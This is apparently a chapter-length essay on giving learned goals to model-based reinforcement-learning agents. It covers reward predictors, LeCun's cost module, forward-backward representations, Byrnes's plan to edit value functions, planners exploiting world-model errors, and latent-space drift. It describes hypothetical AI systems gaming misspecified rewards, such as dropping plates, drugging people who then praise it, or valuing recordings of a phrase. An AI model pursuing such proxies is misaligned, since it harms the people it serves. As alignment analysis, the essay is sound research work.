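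A count like this assumes that the labels cover the events that matter. If a plate breaks in one frame out of 1,000, then 2,000 frames chosen at random will include about two breakages. The engineer would do better to search the recordings for likely breakages and label those. (Benchmarks hide this cost, because their reward is usually a formula that a computer can apply to every frame.)

More labels of the same kind don't help if the predictor has learned a correlate of the goal instead of the goal itself. Suppose the robot's gripper is open and empty in every labelled frame with a plate in the rack, because the operator has just let go, and closed in every other labelled frame. A predictor that scores only whether the gripper is empty then fits every label perfectly, and the planner will soon drop the plate on the floor because that is the quickest way to empty the gripper. The remedy is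 to label frames in which only one of the two is present, such as an empty gripper above an empty rack, or a plate in the rack with the gripper still closed on it. The engineer has to identify the correlate first, though it may become obvious once the robot has dropped a plate or two.

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes imagined the same failure in a much more capable machine. People rate frames of its video from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the frozen network becomes part of what the machine pursues. The machine finds that films of happy people score well, starts making its own, and discovers strange textures that score higher than any real scene. The network had always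 been wrong about those textures, but nobody had labelled anything like them, so training never corrected the error.

In his other example, the machine straps people into beds and gives them heroin through a drip, and they thank it repeatedly. This time the network might answer every question correctly, since the people are present, delighted, full of praise and in no pain. The people who wrote the questions left out most of what they cared about, and no amount of labelling would add it.

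These are thought experiments about a design that Byrnes had to guess at, so they aren't evidence of how often a fitted reward goes wrong. But the film-making machine and the plate-dropping robot both search for high scores, and a search over many possible futures tends to find the ones whose scores are too high.

### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

In LeCun's design the reward appears as a cost, which the agent tries to keep low. The cost C of a state s has an intrinsic part, IC, which engineers write by hand, and a trainable part, TC, which he calls the critic:

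C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a separate drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low battery, and perhaps others for standing up or being with humans. Meta AI adds a term for violating hard-coded limits on behaviour. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task.

The critic predicts the intrinsic cost that lies ahead, so it does the job of a value function with the sign reversed. A memory stores each state s_τ along with its time τ and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, and reduces the error:

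loss = ‖IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ)‖²

If the battery ran out ten minutes after the robot drove past its charger, the critic learns to assign a high cost to driving past the charger when the battery is that low. The memory can hold imagined states as well as real ones, so the critic can also learn from futures that the world model generates. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can compute how a small change in each planned action would change the total cost, and adjust the whole plan at once instead of testing thousands of random plans.

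LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This protects less than it seems to, because the configurator can change the weights on the cost's terms. Suppose a robot can lift a heavy pan in one go, with a force cost of 0.6 and a battery cost of 0.1, or empty it first, with costs of 0.1 and 0.3. With both weights at 1, the totals are 0.7 and 0.4, so the robot empties the pan first. If the configurator reduces the weight on force to 0.2, the totals become 0.22 and 0.32, so the robot lifts the pan in one go, even though the terms themselves haven't changed.

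A hand-written cost also needs inputs it can read. A robot has sensors for force and battery charge, but to avoid a flat battery in an imagined future, it also needs a latent state from which the charge can be read. A probe can test for this. LeCun lists joy in nearby humans as a possible source of empathy, but no sensor measures it. Someone would have to fit a predictor to examples, which would have all the weaknesses of a fitted reward and, under this design, could not be corrected later. An immutable cost that reads a learned latent state also requires the encoder to stay the same, because further learning may change which numbers represent "hot".

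LeCun's design also introduces the cost before the world model has finished learning. One possible intrinsic drive is curiosity, which he includes to give the world model more varied situations to learn from, so in that version a cost is already active while the model learns. He also allows gradients of the cost to flow back through the world model and perception, for learning as well as planning. The architecture permits separate losses or a separate training stage for the world model, but provides neither by default. An engineer would have to block those gradients to separate the losses, or leave out the cost module at first to create a separate stage.

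### Preparing policies for many rewards in advance

With a reward predictor or a cost module, the agent has to plan or train again for each new reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed doing most of that work beforehand. Their method, the forward-backward representation, relies on the successor measure, which records how much discounted time an agent will spend in each state if it follows a given policy π:

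M^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ × the probability of being in s′ after t steps

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in A, always tries to move right, and stops at D. Its discounted time is 1.099 in A, 0.978 in B, 0.871 in C and 0.705 in D. The policy's value for any choice of rewards is each room's discounted time multiplied by its reward, summed over the rooms. A reward of 1 in D gives 0.705, the same as before. If a wet floor in B also gives a reward of −0.1 per step, the total is 0.705 − 0.098 = 0.607. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) states that the successor measure can serve new tasks "by changing only the reward".

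These four numbers are no help when the prize moves to A, because they describe an agent that walks right. The engineer needs successor measures for every policy that might turn out to be the best one. The forward-backward method therefore trains a whole family of policies π_z, where z is a list of d numbers that stands for a task. It also trains two networks, F and B, which each output d numbers. Loosely, F describes where an action leads under a given policy, and B describes how a state can be reached. In the notation of *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), training aims for:

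F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ≈ M^π_z(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent is in state s′. No task reward appears anywhere. When somebody finally supplies a reward r, the agent computes its task code and acts on it:

z_r = the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data

π(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r

This works because Fᵀz_r is the value of an action under the approximation. The value is Σ M × r, and substituting the approximation for M gives Σ FᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)r(s′), which equals Fᵀz_r. The policy for z_r picks the action with the largest Fᵀz_r, which is the best action according to the policy's own values. Changing any of its actions therefore can't improve it, so the policy is optimal. To get this policy, the agent only has to compute the average z_r, and it does no planning.

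If we know the desired state, the code is just B of that state. Touati and Ollivier also subtract a multiple of B of each state the agent should avoid. A kitchen robot could receive the goal "plate in the rack, nothing on the floor" this way, as long as it has examples of both.

#### What the task code leaves out

The whole reward has to pass through d numbers, so some of it gets lost. Suppose d is 2, the four rooms are equally common in the data, and B is (1, 0) for both A and B and (0, 1) for both C and D. A reward of +1 in A and −1 in B gives:

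z_r = ¼ × (1, 0) − ¼ × (1, 0) = (0, 0)

Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, giving it the same code as no reward at all. In their experiments, agents kept their long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally. A kitchen robot with this fault would carry the plate to the dishwasher but be imprecise about which slot to put it in.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact answer requires d to be at least the number of combinations of state and action, which is 8 in the corridor and infinite for a robot with continuous movements. With a smaller d, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount. Touati and Ollivier had already proved that if the average error in FᵀB is at most ε, the policy falls short of the best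 one by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. The two results are compatible because a small d may leave no way to make ε small for every reward. The bound is also loose. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows a shortfall of up to 0.3 times the largest reward.

Zheng and colleagues also doubt that training reliably reaches the right answer, because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. They tested the method in a world with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answer, and errors remained after 100,000 training steps. Their own variant avoids this circular dependence by predicting where the agent that collected the data would go, which is a fixed target, and then improving on that agent's behaviour once. In the same world, its errors fell below one ten-millionth. But its target is easier, and one round of improvement may not be enough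 to find the best policy.

The variant did better than the original on average across ten benchmark domains, by 24% according to the paper's abstract and by a factor of 1.4 according to its results. Most of the difference in points comes from one four-legged body, where the score rose from 246 to 645. Neither version yet achieves the aim of handling "all rewards" well. At moving a cube to a goal, they scored 3 and 2, while a rival method that learns distances to goals scored 30.

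#### A humanoid robot

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, nevertheless trained a forward-backward agent that works on a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained the policy, which controls 29 joints, in thousands of parallel simulations before running it on the robot. A user can give the finished policy a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to follow, and it responds without retraining.

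On a real robot, the policy gets less information from the sensors than the simulator can provide, and the robot's exact masses and friction are unknown. In simulation, an idealised version with full information and unchanging physics collected an average reward of 299 over 500 steps. The version suited to a real robot collected 222 with randomised physics and 207 in a second simulator. This drop of roughly a quarter to a third seems acceptable for a policy that works outside the simulator where it trained.

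A good deal of human guidance went into the supposedly unsupervised stage. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced the algorithm that BFM-Zero builds on, explains that agents exploring without supervision are unlikely to collect useful data with an unstable body that has many joints. (A humanoid that tries things at random mostly falls over.) So Li and colleagues added a reward for moving like the people in a set of 40 motion-capture recordings, and penalties for things like pushing a joint to its limit. During pretraining, the policy maximises:

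F(s, a, z)ᵀz + λ_D × (value of human-like movement) + λ_R × (value of avoiding penalties)

The loss for F and B contains neither of these rewards. The rewards still affect what F and B learn, because the policy collects their training data and F and B predict where that policy will go.

Even without such additions, a forward-backward agent suits an engineer who wants to switch quickly between tasks. It is a poor fit for someone who wants to inspect a system before it can pursue any goal, because the agent spends its reward-free stage learning to pursue a vast range of possible goals and then needs only a z to pursue one.

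### Giving value to a concept the model already has

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes proposes that developers give the AI its goal by editing its value function directly, rather than through a reward function. He illustrates this with a person who hears, at an impressionable moment, from whoever they admire most in the world, that the moon is the best thing there is. That person might start to gaze at the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a NASA mission, and would be horrified if a supervillain planned to blow it up. Nobody had to reward each of these responses separately. The person came to value the concept of the moon highly, and this changed how they valued everything connected with it.

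In Byrnes's account, the cortex produces thoughts and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, assign each thought a value, which he calls its valence. As a simple model, he treats a thought as a combination of concepts and its valence as a weighted average of theirs:

valence of a thought = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

A thought of a moon poster on the wall might have weights of 0.5 for the moon, 0.3 for a poster and 0.2 for a white circle on black. If their valences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the thought's valence is the weighted sum, 0.11, which is hardly worth acting on. If the moon's valence rises to 10 and the other two stay the same, the thought's valence rises to 5.06.

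A plain average gives the wrong valence in the supervillain example, because the thought of an exploding moon also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, with the moon first present and then absent, and that its valence comes from the change, which is negative. He says he is still somewhat unsure of the details, but they matter because a value function that can't distinguish having a thing from losing it would be of little use.

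To do the same to an AI, developers would find the activity in its world model that corresponds to "human flourishing", give that a very high valence, and perhaps set everything else to zero. Byrnes picks this concept partly because an AI could learn it from watching people. He thinks "I am being corrigible & helpful" would be much harder to find, because developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't distinguish sincerity from pretence by its behaviour alone.

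One way to find the right cells is to play videos to the AI and record which ones are active when a character says "human flourishing". Byrnes points out that those cells might stand for a person saying the words, or for a person saying them in a YouTube video, rather than for flourishing itself. An AI that valued that might fill the world with recordings of the phrase. He proposes studying the candidate cells before making the edit, to see when they are and aren't active and what they connect to.

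This could work much like the test for the empty gripper. Developers might show the AI a silent film of healthy friends eating together and a spelling contest in which a child spells out "flourishing". The right cells should respond to the film but not to the contest. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, since developers can test only the situations they think of.

Byrnes also wants the AI to understand that the real world is real and that videos are not. He says this might take some training in a robot body. If so, the AI would need to act before it received its intended values, and something would have to choose its actions. That would make it harder to maintain a separate, purely predictive stage.

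#### What happens after the edit

An AI with every other valence at zero might not recharge its battery, since a full battery would be worth nothing to it. A perfect planner could work out each time that recharging eventually leads to more human flourishing, but Byrnes doubts that a real agent could rely on such reasoning alone. He would let the old valences fade gradually while the AI learned new ones for things that help.

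The corridor shows the sort of pattern Byrnes hopes for. If the developers set D's value to 1 by hand, C gets a value of 0.890 because it leads to D, and its value never exceeds D's. Byrnes expects a useful step to have less valence than the goal it serves. But he concedes that the AI's code would contain no basic distinction between goals and useful steps, and that on reflection the AI might decide it cared about one of the steps for its own sake.

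He is more confident that the AI wouldn't trick itself into believing that everyone is flourishing. The AI would judge the thought of doing so by its present values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't settle for a paper circle taped to the ceiling. In a comment on his plan, a reader replied that people settle for paper moons all the time. If you have only ever perceived the moon as a white disc, the disc may be what you value, and you will then judge any correction by that standard. This seems a fair objection, and it means the edit can only be as good as the AI's concept of flourishing. Developers would want the AI to understand flourishing in some depth before they attach reward to it, which is a reason for a long predictive stage.

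In 2024 Seth Herd grouped Byrnes's plan with similar proposals under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". The others include finding a search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a different concept, and giving a language-model agent its goal in plain words. In each case, developers choose among concepts the system has already learned, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tries to build the right goal from rewarded examples. Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. If you show it examples, it may conclude that you mean charity, but if you could read its mind, you could tell it when it had the right idea.

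The contrast with rewards is real but slightly overstated, because a linear reward predictor on a frozen latent state also uses labelled examples to pick out something the model has already learned. The larger difference is that a reward predictor scores states, and the agent then works out values from those scores by learning or planning, whereas Byrnes would edit the values directly. Any further learning from reward could overwrite those edits.

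Both depend on the same part of the network continuing to represent the concept the developers found there. Herd points out that the meaning of a learned concept can change if any part of the network keeps learning. Byrnes expects his AI's idea of human flourishing to stop being coherent as the AI learns more and the world changes, and his plan gives the developers no control over what the AI would then decide to care about.

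## Acting on the model and retraining it afterwards

A test on held-out recordings weights all of a world model's errors equally, but an agent that plans with the model looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Some of those actions score highly only because the model mispredicts their outcomes. Training the model on the new experience that acting produces can correct such errors, but it may also change the latent state that the reward depends on. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 avoid changing the latent state only because they stop learning when training ends.

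### Model exploitation

Suppose the corridor also has a hatch that leads from room A straight to the prize in D. It opens 1 time in 10 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Someone tried it once in the recordings and it happened to open, so a model that goes by observed frequencies gives it a probability of 1. With the usual discount of 0.9 per step, the agent values the hatch at 0.9. The real value, h, for an agent that keeps trying the hatch is:

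h = 0.9 × [0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × h]

Choosing the hatch is worth 0.09/0.19, or 0.474. Walking through the rooms is worth 0.705, so the agent loses about a third of the value by choosing the hatch. Researchers call it model exploitation when an agent chooses an action that looks good only because its world model is wrong about that action.

One success isn't enough to conclude that the hatch always opens. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which lowers the estimated probability that it opens to 2/3. The hatch is then worth 0.857, and the agent still chooses it. The agent would prefer walking only if the estimate fell below about 0.27.

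A lucky trial like this one becomes likely when there are many hatches. If room A had ten such hatches and someone had tried each of them once, the chance that at least one opened would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The model's estimates would be right on average, because most hatches would have stayed shut and have an estimate of 0. But the agent picks the hatch with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high because the hatch happened to open on its only trial. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same effect in planners that search a latent space, where the search concentrates on action sequences for which the model's error is favourable.

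Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in released world models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. They mostly searched for plans with the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2 also uses, and ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In Wall, a task where the agent has to go through a door into another room, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

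Tian and colleagues traced the failures in Wall to a mistake in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving one. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that work only if the recorded positions are right. After 10 rounds, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans remained when the simulator ran them. After 20 rounds, only 44% remained, so by then the planner was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

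The model's predicted cost was no better than chance at telling failed plans from successful ones, and a check for unusual predictions did no better. This makes sense, because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted outcomes look like an ordinary arrival at the goal.

### Penalties, short predictions and fresh data

The table gives the percentage of Wall problems solved after all 30 rounds of search, without replanning.

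| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Limit each action to the range in the recordings | 52 |
| Penalise disagreement between five models | 61 |
| Penalise plans that don't match their own predictions | 76 |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82 |

A disagreement penalty uses the same signal as Plan2Explore's curiosity, but subtracts it instead of adding it. Suppose five models of the corridor estimate the chance of the hatch opening at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, because they have almost no data on it. The resulting values for the hatch are 0.890, 0.878, 0.818, 0.643 and 0.474. Their average, 0.741, is better than the value of walking, but subtracting their standard deviation, 0.179, leaves 0.562, which is worse. The models have plenty of data on walking and their predictions for it are similar, so the penalty hardly changes its value. MOReL, a harsher method, treats any action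 whose predicted outcome is too uncertain as leading to a dead end.

As in exploration, disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. This may be why the penalty only reached 61% in Wall, where every model learned from the same mislabelled recordings.

Tian and colleagues propose a check for inconsistency within a single plan. Their world models predict one latent state for every five actions. A small extra network learns from the recordings to infer the sum of those five actions from the latent states before and after them. During planning, the network infers this sum from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any difference from the sum of the planned actions. For instance, if the planned movements add up to 10 but the predicted states look like the result of a movement of 5, the penalty is proportional to 5², or 25. The check added at most about 3% to planning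 time. It did not significantly help the six planners that had lost few problems without it, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%, so it makes sense to measure exploitation before trying to reduce it.

Another approach is to trust the model for only a few steps at a time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the reason precise. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, as the corridor model does with walking and the hatch. For a world with finitely many states and actions, it proves that if the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, then apart from trivial cases every model that doesn't rank all policies correctly is exploitable. A more useful question is how far ahead the agent can look before the misrankings become serious. The paper's answer is:

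H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model's largest error in probability for any state and action. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and ε is 1. Then H is 11 steps when δ is 0.01, and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

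Short predictions stop small errors from accumulating, but they don't protect against one large error. For example, the model is wrong about the hatch by 0.9, so H is only about 2, and the error misleads even an agent that looks one step ahead.

Most experiments with shorter predictions also replan frequently. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only a small difference between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests this is probably because it uses a short horizon and replans at every step. In Wall, the ordinary planner solved 88% of problems when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan. Adding the consistency check raised this only to 89%. In the cube-moving task, replanning alone reached 70% and the check raised this to 81%, so replanning doesn't always remove the need for a penalty.

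The most direct remedy is to let the agent act and retrain the model on the results. If the agent tries the hatch three times and fails each time, which happens in 73% of cases, the observed success rate drops to 1 in 4 and the agent goes back to walking. New data corrects overoptimism because the agent tests whatever it is overoptimistic about, but it doesn't correct pessimism. If another hatch nearly always opens but stuck on its only trial, the model predicts that it never opens, and the agent never tries it again. Older algorithms such as R-Max avoid this by steering the agent towards what it is unsure about, so there is a case for keeping some curiosity after the reward arrives.

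In Wall, better data helped more than any penalty. Tian and colleagues corrected the old recordings instead of gathering new ones, so their result shows how much accurate data can help, but not whether an agent would find its own mistakes by acting. Three failures would also be expensive if the untested action could break something, such as dropping a plate to see whether it bounces.

### Better prediction without better control

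Exploitation should eventually go away as the model becomes more accurate, but the two are only weakly related over the range of accuracy that engineers work in. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. They compared how well each model predicted recorded data with how much reward a planner earned by using it. Better prediction tended to go with more reward when the data came from recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of possible states.

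Objective mismatch arises because the model is trained to predict accurately while the planner uses it to seek reward, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help the planner. "Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" demonstrates this with a model of a cart balancing a pole. The planner earned a reward of 176 with the original model. An adjustment to only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, was then designed to make the planner do badly without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's predictions of held-back data became slightly more accurate.

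That model was sabotaged, but Tian and colleagues found a milder case by accident. In Two-Room, recomputing some of LeWorldModel's internal statistics cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, while the planner's success rate went from 77% to 76%.

Part of the explanation is that many errors don't affect any choice. A model that overestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount still picks the right one. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that about half of the squared error in its models' predicted costs was of this kind. Planning depends on ranking the plans correctly, and the models were mediocre at that. The rank correlation between predicted and real costs had a median of 0.53 and was below 0.3 in 29% of cases.

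Robotics benchmarks show a similar gap between realistic predictions and useful ones. *Motubrain* (2026) cites a finding from *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for robots' world models, that a combined score for video quality correlated only weakly (0.36) with success at planning actions. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), one model predicted touch-sensor images more accurately than another (0.456 against 0.278 on a measure of similarity) but never inserted an HDMI plug, while the other succeeded 70% of the time. A third model had both the best predictions and a perfect success rate, so accuracy still matters. Good-looking video can also mislead a planner by not following the commanded action. In *World-in-World* (2025), some models given only commands to move forward generated views that drifted off course.

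The choice of measure seems to explain much of this. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) tested how well visual representations captured the true state of a simulated scene, and found that this predicted a policy's success much better than existing measures. Engineers should therefore probably pay more attention to probes for the facts that matter than to average error or how the video looks.

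Changing what the model learns is harder without reward. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's path, which helped when data was scarce, but they pointed out that this is impractical when nobody knows the best path in advance. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reviewed 46 papers that proposed solutions and found that value equivalence was the most common approach. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) went further and trained the model and policy on the same objective, a lower bound on expected reward.

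These methods give up the separate losses that a reward-free stage depends on. An engineer who wants to keep those losses can choose between versions of the model using the test with random goals, since it measures control without favouring any one goal. Wei and colleagues also note that when a model stays fixed after pretraining, something else, such as a pessimistic penalty, has to keep the policy from exploiting its errors.

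### Retraining on the agent's own experience

Once the agent acts for reward, the new data it collects depends on that reward, even if the model was first trained on data collected independently of it. This can matter quickly, as it did for the balancing cart, which earned its reward at the centre of the track. As training went on, the cart's recorded positions clustered more tightly there. When Lambert and colleagues used the same models to balance the pole at other points on the track, the cart did well near the centre and worse further out.

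The narrowing does make the model better at predicting the places the agent goes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a model closely to the agent's own behaviour is tolerable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. If the owner expects to change the goal, the narrowing defeats part of the purpose of the reward-free stage.

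Retraining the world model can also make an existing reward predictor wrong. Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers, and a plate in the rack has the latent state (1, 0). A reward predictor with weights (1, 0) gives it a reward of 1. If retraining rotates the latent space by 90 degrees, the same scene becomes (0, 1), and the unchanged predictor gives it a reward of 0.

The world model can predict as well as before if its predictor has rotated along with the encoder. LeWorldModel's loss, for example, depends on the distances between vectors and on whether the vectors form a round cloud. A rotation changes neither, so training does not tend to undo it.

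The plate in the rack has lost its reward, and another state may now earn it. If a plate on the floor used to be at (0, −1), with a reward of 0, the same rotation moves it to (1, 0), and the robot now earns 1 for putting plates on the floor. Actual retraining is unlikely to produce an exact quarter turn, but smaller turns would also lower the reward for the plate in the rack, to 0.87 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. A value function or policy that reads the latent state becomes outdated in the same way, as would the valences that Byrnes proposes to edit. A goal image avoids this problem because the new encoder encodes both the image and the current scene.

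#### Keeping the reward connected

The simplest way to prevent this is to freeze the encoder and keep training only the part that predicts the effects of actions. The drawback is that the latent state can never include information the encoder doesn't already capture, such as whether a plate is cracked. Freezing also protects a reward only if it is computed directly from the encoder's output. Dreamer 4 freezes its image encoder, but its reward predictor uses a summary inside the larger network that predicts frames, and further training could change that summary.

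Alternatively, the engineer can let the whole model change and then refit the reward. This requires keeping the original labelled images, not just their latent states, because the new model encodes the images differently. In the rotated example, the labelled image of a plate in the rack now encodes as (0, 1), so refitting produces the weights (0, 1) and the reward is correct again. Storing 2,000 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels takes only about 25 megabytes, and fitting a few hundred weights takes little computation. Relearning the value function and policy takes more. The robot also has to stop acting until the new reward is ready, and the old labels don't cover situations that nobody had seen when they were made.

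Replaying old recordings alongside new ones keeps the model from forgetting the pantry while the robot spends a month at the sink. If half of each training batch is old, though, the model trains on only half as much new experience per update. Replay alone doesn't keep the learned reward function matched to the latent space, because a model whose latent space has rotated predicts the old recordings as well as the original did. The engineer could penalise changes to the encodings of old images to hold the latent space in place, but this makes it harder for the model to reorganise what it has learned. Training the encoder on the old reward labels as well would help, but then the reward loss would no longer be separate from the prediction loss.

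There is less evidence about these choices than about exploitation. Wang and colleagues attribute their robot's success after fine-tuning largely to its having practised in a broad range of situations beforehand, which also made its performance degrade less. This suggests that broad early experience makes later retraining safer. But their fine-tuning used new demonstrations to adjust only the encoder and the policy, and its loss didn't involve the reward predictor or the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions. A planner that kept using those parts would be giving them latent states from an encoder that had since changed.

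Refitting the reward on stored images, with enough replay to preserve older knowledge, seems the best default for a robot that has to keep learning. It ties the reward to scenes that a person has judged, so a change in the latent space does no lasting harm. But it assumes that the person's judgement still makes sense given what the model has learned since.

### When the concept itself changes

If people have labelled images of plates as clean or dirty and the robot later learns about bacteria, its concept of a clean plate splits into two, plates that look clean and plates that are free of germs. Nobody could see the difference in the old images, so the labels fit both concepts equally well. Refitting to those labels will produce one of the concepts, or some mixture, for reasons unrelated to what the owner wanted.

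De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model its environment. If the agent's goal refers to things in its old ontology, the goal may be undefined in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may contain nothing that the goal refers to.

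One way out is to define the goal by what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. Refitting a reward on stored images relies on much the same idea. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the owner cares about the world, and an observation is only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate. He prefers to translate the goal from the old model into the new one:

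U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U_old(s′)

φ gives the probability that a state s of the new model corresponds to each state s′ of the old one. The utility U of s is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, he searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

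He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other four places got 0, as most people would expect.

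De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and the computation becomes intractable when the list is long, which rules out a latent space learned from camera images. His example is also an easy one, because a corridor of any length has a right-hand end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, the same translation would give the five new places utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. Whether the middle place should get half the utility depends on why the owner wanted the agent to stand there, and neither model contains that information.

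## Evidence that brains learn to predict without reward

An engineer has to arrange the reward-free stage for a machine. This may be easier in an AI that learns as a brain does, if animals already learn about the world without reward. No animal lives without reward, but experimenters can withhold one reward while an animal gathers experience, then introduce it to test what the animal has learned. Psychologists have done this with rats since the 1920s, and neuroscientists can now record how the cortex changes during such experiments.

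### Rats that explored without food

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from day 1, another from day 3, and a third from day 7. The two later groups kept entering dead ends while the maze held no food, but their errors fell steeply soon after they first found some.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 in a maze with 14 choice points. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found it every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had been learning the layout before they found food but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

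Trial and error doesn't easily explain such a sudden improvement. Suppose a rat learns only the value of each choice, and updates it from the value of the next choice. The first meal raises the value of the last choice, the second meal raises the value of the choice before it, and the food doesn't affect the first of the 14 choices until the 14th meal. The rat could instead credit every turn on the way to the food, but then it would also credit its turns into dead ends. A rat that already knows where each turn leads needs only one meal to work out which turns to take, just as the agent in the four-room corridor needed only new values when its owner moved the prize.

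But *Tell me why* (2024), an article on episodic memory, notes that even without food, getting out of the maze was a small reward. A behaviourist could argue that this reward slightly reinforced the correct turns each day, and that food then gave the rat a much stronger reason to make them. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found two persistent errors about these experiments: that they show unequivocally that learning doesn't need reinforcement, and that behavioural theories can't account for the results.

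A later experiment by Karn and Munn helps separate the two explanations. They removed some rats from the maze when the rats reached the empty place where food would later appear. They let other rats explore for the same length of time but removed them from wherever they happened to be, so leaving the maze didn't reinforce any particular route. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, report that the rats removed from arbitrary places later learned the route to the food better than rats that hadn't explored, but not as well as the rats whose exploration had always ended at the future food site. Leaving the maze therefore can't explain all of latent learning, though it might explain the additional benefit of ending at the food site.

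Menezes and colleagues offer a reward-free explanation of that benefit. Their simulated agent learns a successor representation, which, like the successor measure in the forward-backward method, records where the agent's behaviour tends to lead. The agent explored for 50 trials with every reward set to zero, then received a reward at the goal for another 50. It learned faster if it had explored towards the future goal than if it had explored at random, towards the wrong place, or not at all. However, the simulation also replayed the experience of staying at the goal, to imitate the time that real rats spent confined there, and this replay may account for some of the advantage.

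Exploring towards the wrong place can even do harm at first. In a pool of water, Sutherland and Linggard gave rats repeated experience of a platform in one location and then moved it. The rats initially took longer to find the new location than rats that had never seen the pool, but soon overtook them. (A platform is presumably a relief to a swimming rat, so this experience was hardly free of reward.)

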